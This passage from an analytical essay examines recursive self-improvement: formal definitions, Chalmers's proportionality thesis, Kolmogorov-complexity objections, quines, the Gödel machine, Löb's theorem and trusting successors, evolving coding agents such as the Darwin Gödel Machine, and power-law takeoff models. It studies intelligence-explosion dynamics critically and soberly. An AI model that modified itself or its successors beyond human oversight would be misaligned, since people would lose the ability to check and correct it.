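A sequence can satisfy the definition even if its programs never get better at making their successors. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, restates the definition with the "identity goal", where the score is the number that the program outputs. Suppose program number $i$ outputs $i \times t$ when it has $t$ steps, and on the input $-1$ outputs a copy of itself with $i$ raised by one. With 100 steps, the first program scores 100, the second 200 and the third 300. The scores rise forever, but every program makes its successor by the same small edit. The definition allows this because it requires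 progress towards $G$, which need not have anything to do with designing programs.

Mahoney announced his definition together with a working program, which he called "(rather trivial)". Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, argued that self-rewriting is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. A program that replaces its own instructions can equally well be described as a fixed program that updates some stored numbers. Two days after his announcement, Mahoney accepted this as a reason why any such program would be trivial. He conceded that under his definitions RSI was no different from a simple program with a goal that would do better with more running time. In the example above, a single program that counted upwards could replace the whole sequence.

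He still thought there was a distinction to find. He would count books on how to write books as self-improvement, but not evolution or schooling, because in those cases the system and its agents have different goals. He wanted the agents making the improvements to know the goal and be able to test their offspring against it, but he did not know how to express this requirement as a property of programs.

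### Wang's search through a finite set

Ten years later, *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) proposed a definition that uses a finite set of programs and a score function in which lower is better. The system starts with one program, which generates another from the set as a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise, the system discards it and the current program generates another. A program may therefore generate worse candidates, as long as the system can detect that they are worse.

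On its own, this describes almost any search by trial and error. If programs were scored on chess skill, for example, the search would produce better chess players that might be no better at generating programs. To make the process recursive, Wang scores each program by the average number of steps the system would need to get from it to a target, which is the best program in the set. A lower score is therefore better, regardless of the program's other abilities.

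Wang also assumes that each program has fixed probabilities of generating the others, regardless of what happened earlier. This makes the process a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. His example has four programs:

| Current program | Generates $p_1$ | Generates $p_2$ | Generates $p_3$ | Generates $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
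| $p_2$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $p_3$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $p_4$ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

The target, $p_1$, has a score of 0. Scoring the other programs looks circular, because the number of steps from a program to the target depends on which candidates the system accepts, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoids this by starting at the target and always setting the lowest remaining score next.

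At first only the target counts as an improvement. From $p_2$ the system reaches the target with probability $0.75$ at each step, so it takes $1/0.75 = 4/3$ steps on average. From $p_3$ the probability is $0.25$ and the average is 4 steps, and from $p_4$ the probability is 0. The lowest average, $4/3$, becomes the score of $p_2$.

The system will now also accept $p_2$ as an improvement on $p_3$ or $p_4$. Let $E_3$ be the expected number of steps from $p_3$. One step always passes. A quarter of the time it leads to the target, a quarter of the time to $p_2$ with $4/3$ steps still to go, and half the time the system stays at $p_3$:

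$$E_3 = 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac43 + \tfrac12 E_3, \qquad \text{so } E_3 = \tfrac83.$$

From $p_4$, the system takes an average of $1/0.58$ steps to reach $p_2$ and another $4/3$ steps after that, for a total of about 3.06. The final scores are 0, $4/3$, $8/3$ and 3.06.

The last two are close even though $p_4$ can never generate the target. This is because $p_4$ often generates $p_2$, which usually does generate it. If the score counted only direct generation of the target, $p_4$ would be rated worthless.

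Wang then simulated random sets of up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) programs. In each set, one program picks from the whole set with equal probability, and each of the others can generate only a random selection of between 10 and 100 programs. Starting from the program that picks from the whole set, the expected number of steps to the target grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. A straight line fitted against the logarithm accounted for 98 per cent of the variation. A search that kept picking at random from the whole set would take twice as many steps with each doubling, and about a million for the largest set. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, every run reached the target.

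However, Wang computed the scores beforehand, which he admits takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The calculation needs about $n \log n + m$ operations, where $n$ is the number of programs and $m$ is the number of links from a program to one that it can generate. For a million programs with an average of 55 links each, that is roughly 80 million operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million checks. The calculation also starts from the best program, so that program must already be known. The simulation shows that a quick route to the best program exists in these random sets, but it doesn't provide a way to follow that route without knowing the best program in advance.

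Wang leaves open what happens when the score is biased, noisy or inconsistent. Suppose the score in the four-program example makes one mistake and ranks $p_4$ ahead of $p_2$ and $p_3$. From $p_4$ the system can generate only $p_4$ or $p_2$, which it now rejects, so a run that reaches $p_4$ never leaves it. The first program the system accepts after $p_3$ is equally likely to be $p_1$, $p_2$ or $p_4$, so a third of runs from $p_3$ get stuck. Yampolskiy similarly worries that bugs too slight to detect may build up over the generations until a system misjudges its own successors.

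The speed of the search also depends on how good programs are spread among bad ones. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, arranges programs on a grid and assigns their abilities with an algorithm designed to draw artificial mountain ranges. The current program searches a block of the grid around itself, and the block is larger for more able programs. Ability jumped suddenly after the first step in 9 of 14 runs, in one case by a factor of about 16. But the algorithm gives very few programs an ability of zero, while most real programs would be useless as designers. The model is also one that niplav no longer much endorses. Neither toy search is good evidence about real programs, because nobody knows what the space of real programs looks like.

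### Judging a successor

One of Wang's suggestions for a practical score is to give each program design tasks whose results someone can evaluate. This resembles the average score in the parity condition, and Zelikman and colleagues judged their improvers this way. It doesn't require knowing the best program in advance, but someone still has to choose the tasks and how to mark them. When a contributor to another mailing list proposed measuring efficiency as output relative to resources used, Mahoney (2008) replied that a program printing "paperclip" forever would then count as intelligent.

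Mahoney's own standard was that the parent alone should judge its children. The parent must then be able to test a child that is more able than itself. For this, Mahoney considered puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the two large prime factors of a number. The parent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two compete on these puzzles, and the loser is eliminated.

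He found several faults with this. A game like chess limits improvement, since no program can do better than perfect play. Factoring ever larger numbers has no such limit, but nobody has proved that factoring, or any other puzzle with quickly checkable answers, is hard for a sufficiently clever program. Even a proof would not be enough, because a type of puzzle can be hard in general and still include many easy cases. For example, finding numbers in a list that add up to zero is thought to be hard, but it is easy if the list contains both 5 and −5. A more able child program will find subtler shortcuts, so its parent has to get better at setting puzzles, but the contest doesn't select for that skill.

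This is a serious difficulty for a program with no outside input. A program with outside input could test its successors on problems from people or nature, though it would then no longer evaluate them entirely on its own. Alternatively, a program could try to prove that a successor is better before switching to it, which is the idea behind the Gödel machine.

### The proportionality thesis

A sequence of programs can improve forever and still gain little in total. Chalmers wants a sequence that reaches AI++, his term for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls the first system beyond human level AI₁ and its maker, human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is $\delta$. Each later system counts as the next in the series only if it is more intelligent than its maker by at least $\delta$.

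The argument that led from M1 to M2 and M3 then becomes an induction, a proof in which each case leads to the next. Each AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁, and will do so barring a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention. Since every step is at least $\delta$, enough steps will reach AI++.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains against this argument. Suppose that AI₀ has an ability of 1 and that the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After $n$ generations the ability is

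$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^n} = 2 - \tfrac{1}{2^n}.$$

Each generation covers half of the remaining distance to 2, so none reaches it. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers correctly points out that his definitions exclude this series, because every gain has to be at least $\delta$. But with that requirement, the induction fails at its first step. Here $\delta$ is ½, so AI₁, which has an ability of 1.5, would have to build a system with an ability of 2. The best it can build has an ability of 1.75, so there is no AI₂.

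To get from each system to the next, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which he also states formally. Let $G(x)$ measure some capacity of system $x$, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ in any system that $x$ can create. The thesis is that whenever $a$ has a higher $G$ than $b$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

In other words, a designer that is 50 per cent better can create systems that are at least 50 per cent better. If AI₁ has $r$ times the capacity of AI₀, where $r > 1$, then AI₂, the best system AI₁ can create, has at least $r$ times the capacity of anything AI₀ can create, including AI₁. By the same argument, capacity after $n$ generations is at least $r^n$ times the original, so it eventually exceeds any finite level.

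The shrinking series breaks this rule. It arises when a system of ability $g$ can create one of ability $1 + g/2$, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The first step raises ability by 50 per cent, from 1 to 1.5, but it raises the best ability that the designer can create by only about 17 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.75. If a system could instead create one of ability $1.5g$, the series would be 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and it would grow without limit. Both series start with the same 50 per cent increase, so someone who saw an AI build a successor 50 per cent better than itself could not tell from that alone whether the process was about to stall.

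Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed "a computer", while an average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that designers can improve step by step, but can also leap to a promising kind of design they see some way off. The Turing example is weak evidence because Turing built on other people's work, and because we can infer little from two humans about designers far more capable than both. However, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system.

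At one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher offered a parody of the argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds here, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because brains have limited capacity. AI design may well be different. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other must be relying on some fact about design. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

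### The complexity objection

A program can write a program more complex than itself, which refutes the simple form of another objection Mahoney listed among the arguments against RSI. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, an imagined machine that makes copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so at some point a machine no more complex than the original must produce one that is more complex.

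A more careful version of the objection does hold for closed sequences, those with no randomness and no information from outside. In such a sequence the first program, $p_1$, determines all the others. A complete description of the $n$th program, $p_n$, therefore needs only three parts: the shortest description of $p_1$, the number $n$, and an instruction to run $p_1$, then run its output, and so on until program $n$ appears. The instruction has a fixed length. Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. So

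$$K(p_n) \le K(p_1) + O(\log n),$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, as before, and $O(\log n)$ is an amount that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of $\log n$.

This increase is very slow. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, so, not counting the fixed instruction, the millionth program can be only a few dozen bits more complex than the first, however long its code is. Mahoney proved a similar bound for his own sequences, and Yampolskiy infers from it that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

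That conclusion doesn't follow, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure ability. McCabe points out that a billion computers are probably not vastly more complex than one, although they can do far more. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on the objection, notes that adding random bits to a system makes it more complex but no better at mathematics. The essay also describes a hypothetical 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which intelligent life evolves and spreads between galaxies. By this measure, the civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits, much less than that of a single human brain.

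*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes another version of the objection, from Twitter, that defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions and then considers the complexity of the programs that make them. But better predictions don't require more complexity either. A table of sunrise times with a thousand random misprints takes more bits to describe than the correct table but predicts sunrise less well.

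Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Suppose a program takes a minute to find the best move in any position of a simple board game. It spends two years working through all one million positions, stores the answers in a table, and outputs a successor that just looks up the move. The successor's code is far longer, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly higher, because the first program is already a short description of how to compute the table. The successor also answers almost instantly, so unlike its parent, it can play when the time limit is less than a minute per move.

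The same point refutes an argument that Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof that deliberate self-improvement can't happen. In the argument, a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Because the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, the program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares the underlying idea to claiming that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Solving a problem differs from building something that solves it when the budget is fixed, as in the parity condition, though there may be no difference with unlimited time.

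The objection is right for at least one ability, solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all others, and one that does it correctly for every program up to a certain size must be at least about that complex itself. A closed sequence could therefore increase that size by only about $\log n$ bits in $n$ generations. *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts this limit but expects real programs to fall so far short of it that it would hardly matter.

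The bound also stops applying once a system takes in information that was not in the first program, for example by reading a new book or running an experiment. McCabe notes that any real device receives hugely complex input.

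## Programs that inspect, prove and rewrite themselves

Before a machine can build a better designer, it has to be able to build something at least as complex as itself. Von Neumann found persuasive arguments both for and against this being possible. A machine tool is more complex than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it plus instructions for building it, so complexity should fall with each generation. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and evolution has made them far more complex.

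### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures from December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann reconciled the two arguments by proposing a threshold. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, but a machine above that minimum can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process can even "become explosive". He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He also admitted that nobody knew how to define or measure this complexity. The closest he came was "the potentiality to do things", which is nearer to ability than to length of description.

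To show that machines above the threshold are possible, von Neumann designed one with three parts. Part A can build any machine from loose components by reading a tape that describes it. Part B copies tapes. Part C has B copy the tape, has A build the machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine builds a second one with its own tape, which can then reproduce in the same way. No part has to contain a copy of itself, because the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to duplicate.

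The tape can also describe any additional part, D. A parent with only A, B and C then builds a child that also has D. A random change to D's description passes to all later generations, as a genetic mutation does, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually stops the machines from reproducing.

But D's design was on the tape from the start, and von Neumann did not explain where better designs would come from. He also lacked a score function for the successors his rule produced. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he asked whether machines can evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, and noted that the question first needed a clearer definition of "efficiency".

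### Programs that contain their own description

A program can't simply include a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to be shorter than the whole. It can use von Neumann's trick instead, as this line of the programming language Python does:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program stores the template, which is the part in quotation marks, under the name `c`. The last instruction fills the gap in the template, marked `%r`, with the template itself and prints the result. (Inside a template, Python writes a single per cent sign as `%%`.) The output is exactly the line above, so the program is a quine, a program that prints its own text. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) match the quine's parts to those of von Neumann's machine, with the template as the tape.

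Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this from printing to any computation. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Then there is a program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. In other words, $e$ and $f(e)$ do the same thing on every input. Suppose that $f$ turns any text into a program that prints the number of characters in that text. The theorem then guarantees a program that prints its own length, without anyone telling it what its text is.

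To prove this, define $d(u)$ for any program $u$ as the program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs the resulting program. Let $v$ be a program that takes $u$ and returns $f(d(u))$, and set $e = d(v)$. By definition, $e$ runs $v$ on $v$'s own text, which produces $f(d(v)) = f(e)$, and then runs that program. So $e$ does whatever $f(e)$ does. Since $f$ can be any such procedure, a program can also simulate, test or edit its own text.

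### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial code contains a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The code also includes axioms for standard mathematics and axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what the designers know about the environment, the initial contents of memory and the machine's goal. The memory contents that the axioms describe include the code itself, which is possible for the same reason that quines are.

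The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the complete internal state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the expected end of its life. Time spent searching for proofs counts against the machine, because it could have spent that time earning rewards.

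The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs. Each has a starting probability $P$, and in round $i$ it gets up to $2^i P$ steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 steps in round 10. If some program would find the needed proof, the searcher finds it within a fixed multiple of the time that program would take alone. The multiple is proportional to $1/P$, so it can be enormous.

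Alongside a proof, each of these programs can write a candidate for rewriting the machine. The machine runs the candidate only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \text{ with switch} = 1,\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \text{ with switch} = 0,\ Env(t_1)\big]$$

A switch of 1 means that the machine runs the candidate at time $t_1$, and 0 means that it carries on unchanged.

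A machine that carries on unchanged also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose it would earn a reward of 100 if it never changed, and has found a rewrite that would bring 110. If more searching would lead to a rewrite with a net reward of 130, then not switching is worth 130, the target theorem is false, and the machine should keep searching. If more searching would lead only to 105, the theorem is true, and the machine switches once it has a proof. Schmidhuber argues on this basis that every rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one later.

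"Globally optimal" overstates the theorem, which compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would otherwise find. If the searcher would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, a rewrite that raises the total from 100 to 101 counts as globally optimal, even if a good engineer could write one worth 1,000. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the argument works only if they are true. If the axioms describe the environment consistently but incorrectly, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is good.

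Schmidhuber acknowledges another limit: the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Some proofs should be easy. For instance, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to make the change. But one can construct environments in which no target theorem has a proof. Schmidhuber replies that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because human designers constantly adopt changes when tests suggest that they help. A machine that waited for proof could fall far behind people who knew no more than it did.

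### Recognising an improvement

No program can determine, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. Suppose a designer solves 80 tasks out of 100. For any program $Q$, we can write a successor that first runs $Q$ and, if $Q$ stops, solves 90 of the tasks. If $Q$ runs forever, the successor solves none. The successor is therefore an improvement exactly when $Q$ stops, so a program that judged every such successor correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

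Rice's theorem generalises this example to any property of the function that a program computes, such as earning at least a certain utility. Unless all programs have the property or none do, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that any evaluator that always gives an answer will wrongly accept or reject some successors.

The parity condition can often still be tested. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but many particular successors are easy to judge. The theorem also assumes unlimited running time. If the budget $b$ is a number of steps, a tester can run the successor for $b$ steps on each of a hundred problems and score the output. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid undecidability in the same way, by cutting off every evaluation after $T$ steps. The tester still can't be certain about problems outside the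 sample, but the same is true when testing a human designer.

### Trusting a successor

Another obstacle arises when a program and its successor both rely on proofs. Suppose the parent reasons from axioms $A$, and the successor will take an action only if $A$ proves that it is safe. The parent usually can't work out which actions the successor will choose, since a better designer will find things that the parent would have missed. So the parent needs a general argument that whatever the successor does is safe, because it acts only on proofs and whatever $A$ proves is true. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vinge's point that it is hard to predict minds better than one's own.

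The argument breaks down at "whatever $A$ proves is true". Löb's theorem applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For every statement $X$:

> If $A$ proves "if $A$ proves $X$, then $X$ is true", then $A$ proves $X$.

By Löb's theorem, $A$ can prove that a proof of $X$ in $A$ would make $X$ true only if $A$ can already prove $X$. Let $X$ be $0 = 1$. If $A$ could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove this implication for $0 = 1$. It would then also prove $0 = 1$, so it would be inconsistent. To establish that its successor is safe, the parent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe separately, which requires predicting them.

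The Gödel machine runs into this difficulty because its utility function covers the rest of its lifetime. A proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later rewrites, which Schmidhuber presents as an advantage because nobody has to build a separate improver for the improver. But the machine will accept those later rewrites based on its own proofs, and it can't prove in general that its proofs are right. A rewrite that only speeds up a subroutine may avoid the problem if the machine can show that it would make the same decisions sooner. Proving that a rewrite is safe is much harder when the rewrite changes later decisions.

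One way around this is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let $A_1$ be $A$ plus the statement that everything $A$ proves is true. A parent that uses $A_1$ can trust a successor that uses $A$. Similarly, a parent that uses $A_2$ can trust a successor that uses $A_1$, and so on. But each generation uses up one level, so this method can't support an unlimited sequence of successors. A program that starts with $A_5$ can hand over five times before its descendant is left with $A$ and can no longer trust a successor that uses $A$.

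Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also mention probabilistic reflection, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, and call it a partial solution. It replaces proof with probabilities, so that a system can hold nearly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the exact certainty that leads to contradiction. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's own approach is to accept approximate trust over a limited run of $T$ steps. This avoids Löb's theorem but doesn't catch a fault that first appears at step $T+1$.

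### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang want to find the equivalent of von Neumann's threshold for AI, and suggest that it is introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation. They build an introspective program out of three procedures that always finish. The simulator $f_T$ runs a program for at most $T$ steps and records what happens. The evaluator $V$ judges the record, and the modifier $M$ rewrites the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem then provides a program $\omega$ that applies all three to its own text and outputs a successor,

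$$\omega' = M(V(f_T(\omega))).$$

The successor does the same to itself, which gives a sequence of programs. (Their application of the theorem, read literally, gives a program that behaves like its successor instead of printing it, but an extra print instruction fixes this.)

The framework provably includes the Gödel machine. If $V$ accepts only rewrites that come with a proof of the target theorem, and $M$ searches for such proofs, then $\omega$ makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine and shares its optimality.

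Their completeness theorem, which claims that any introspective program can turn into any other program, is less convincing. The stored modifier completely determines what a program turns into, so a program whose modifier returns every text unchanged never changes. The proof avoids this by bringing in different procedures: an evaluator that accepts everything and, for the final step, a modifier that outputs the desired program. This shows only that some modifier produces each target program. To choose a modifier that outputs a better designer, someone must already have found that designer.

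Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that if a program can compute any edit to its own text, and nothing outside supplies that text, then it must contain a description of itself and a part that expands it, like a quine. The theorem does not apply to most real software, since an ordinary program can open the file that holds its code. They accept this but regard a program that relies on such a file as not fully autonomous.

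The conjecture is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this introspective structure. In an informal version, there is also a critical level of self-modelling, below which attempts at improvement degrade and above which each round brings real gains. None of the theorems establishes the informal version. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say their results don't guarantee rising performance, and they have no single scale for measuring how close a system is to the threshold.

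Today's language models have been described as "quasi-introspective". They can partly judge what they know, but the evidence is mixed on whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model could. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, the billions of numbers that determine what they do.

### Self-reference and design parity

Self-reference alone is far too low a threshold for design parity. A program that outputs a copy of itself with a counter raised by one has complete access to its own text, and its descendants go on forever without designing anything. Such a program can be written in any general-purpose language. The quine above has 41 characters, compared with von Neumann's millions of parts, largely because the software that runs Python carries out most of the operations. Von Neumann warned that the number would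 depend on the choice of parts.

Self-reference isn't necessary for parity either, since human designers are the baseline and they can't read their own source code. A machine that matched them could write a new designer from scratch without looking at its own code, which is all that Chalmers's argument from M1 to M2 requires. Access to its own code would still give the machine a convenient starting point.

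The quality of the modifier's changes and how well the evaluator judges them matter more. The experiments by Zelikman and colleagues support this. They used three language models in the same self-referential set-up, and self-rewriting helped only with the strongest, so any threshold in those results is in the model's ability.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged each rewrite by programming tests instead of by proof. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a change to its program and makes that change in a new agent. The new agent tries 10 tasks, and more if it does well. Any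 new agent that runs and can still edit code then joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The run on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, took about two weeks. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

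Two control experiments suggest why it worked. When only the original agent, not the improved ones, made edits, progress soon tapered off. When the researchers removed the archive and each agent built on the latest version, one bad edit made later improvement harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their parents, so keeping only improvements would have cut off that lineage.

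People set the benchmark, the language model, and the methods for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and these stayed fixed. The design also assumes that an agent that is better at programming is better at improving itself. This is plausible when the agent's job is programming, since rewriting its own code is a programming task, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its code.

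### Scoring descendants and editing the improver

Even among programmers, the best agent may not be the best parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, therefore scores each agent by the results of its whole family. It adds up the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved, $S$, and failed, $F$, and computes

$$\text{CMP} = \frac{S}{S + F}.$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent Y solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 52 of 80. Pooling each clade's results gives X a CMP of 0.32 and Y a CMP of 0.60, so the search favours Y as a parent. Chalmers drew a similar distinction between a system's own capacity, $G$, and the capacity of the best system it can create, $G'$.

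*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the theorem behind this, which is that access to the true CMP would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, under reasonable assumptions. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the search has to estimate it from those it has already produced. Wang's search had a similar problem, since its scores required knowing the best program in advance.

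The next step was to make the improvement procedure editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this development from the original Gödel machine through the Darwin version. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites agents into one program that can change both. They ran each version five times on two jobs outside programming: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen.

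| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is misleading because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format. The full version's lead over the hand-adapted one is not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the system replaced the human work of adapting the improver but did not clearly do it better.

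Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also measured the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to solve tasks. They held an improver fixed, let it generate new agents for 50 rounds, and recorded how much the best one outperformed the starting agent. On a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards achieved large gains, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code that came with it.

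This is much better evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense than a rising benchmark score, because it shows that the later improvers were better at improving. But it compares evolved improvers with a very weak starting point, and it does not show that the gains continue or speed up from one generation to the next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. They also say that the language models, tasks and evaluation were fixed, as was the choice of parents in the main experiments.

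### Evolving the evaluator

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. They reserve "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go partway towards this by letting evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. One evaluator stays in place for a set period while challengers develop. At the end, the system compares them all on answers that people or objective tests have already settled, and a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on them. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

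The settled answers stop the evaluators from drifting too far. Let $Q$ now stand for an evaluator's true accuracy on them, and suppose that every estimate of $Q$ is within $\eta$ of the truth. The evaluator with the highest estimate then satisfies

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

If the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. This guarantee is far weaker than a Gödel machine's proof, but the system can obtain it. It covers only accuracy on the settled answers, and an evaluator that is accurate on those can still have a bias that matters elsewhere. In the paper-writing experiments, a reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this in their own system by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting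 AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, their best agent passed 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a search with fixed evaluators. On Polyglot, its lead was small, at 71.7 per cent to 69.9 per cent. People still supplied the settled answers, the scoring system and the language model.

The DeepSWE results also allow a comparison between rewriting the program around a model and letting the model think for longer. The coding agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting, while the agent that rewrote them used the same model at high effort. In a simple standard program, the model passed 68.8 per cent of the tasks at low effort and 83.0 per cent at high effort. Raising the effort therefore gained about as much as the whole evolutionary search. The evolved agent reached 85.7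 per cent at medium effort and did no better at high effort, so the two gains only partly add up.

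## Growth that becomes infinite in finite time

Since pass rates stop at 100 per cent, mathematical models of an intelligence explosion use a capability measure instead, a single number $A$ that usually has no maximum, and a rule for how fast $A$ rises when systems of that capability do the design work. The most common rule is a power law:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = aA^p$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant $a$ scales this rate, and the exponent $p$ is its elasticity, so a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate by about $p$ per cent. The value of $p$ depends on how much more a better designer gets done and on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

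### Three exponents

To solve the equation for any $p$ other than 1, divide both sides by $A^p$ and integrate from the starting capability $A_0$:

$$A^{1-p} = A_0^{1-p} - a(p-1)t$$

If $p$ is above 1, the exponent $1-p$ is negative, so $A$ grows as the right-hand side shrinks. It becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, at the blow-up time

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{a(p-1)}.$$

If $p$ is below 1, the right-hand side keeps growing, but $A$ is finite at every date. If $p$ is 1, the solution is the exponential $A_0e^{at}$, which is also finite.

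If $A_0 = 1$, $a = 0.5$ per year and $p = 1.2$, the blow-up time is $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$ years.

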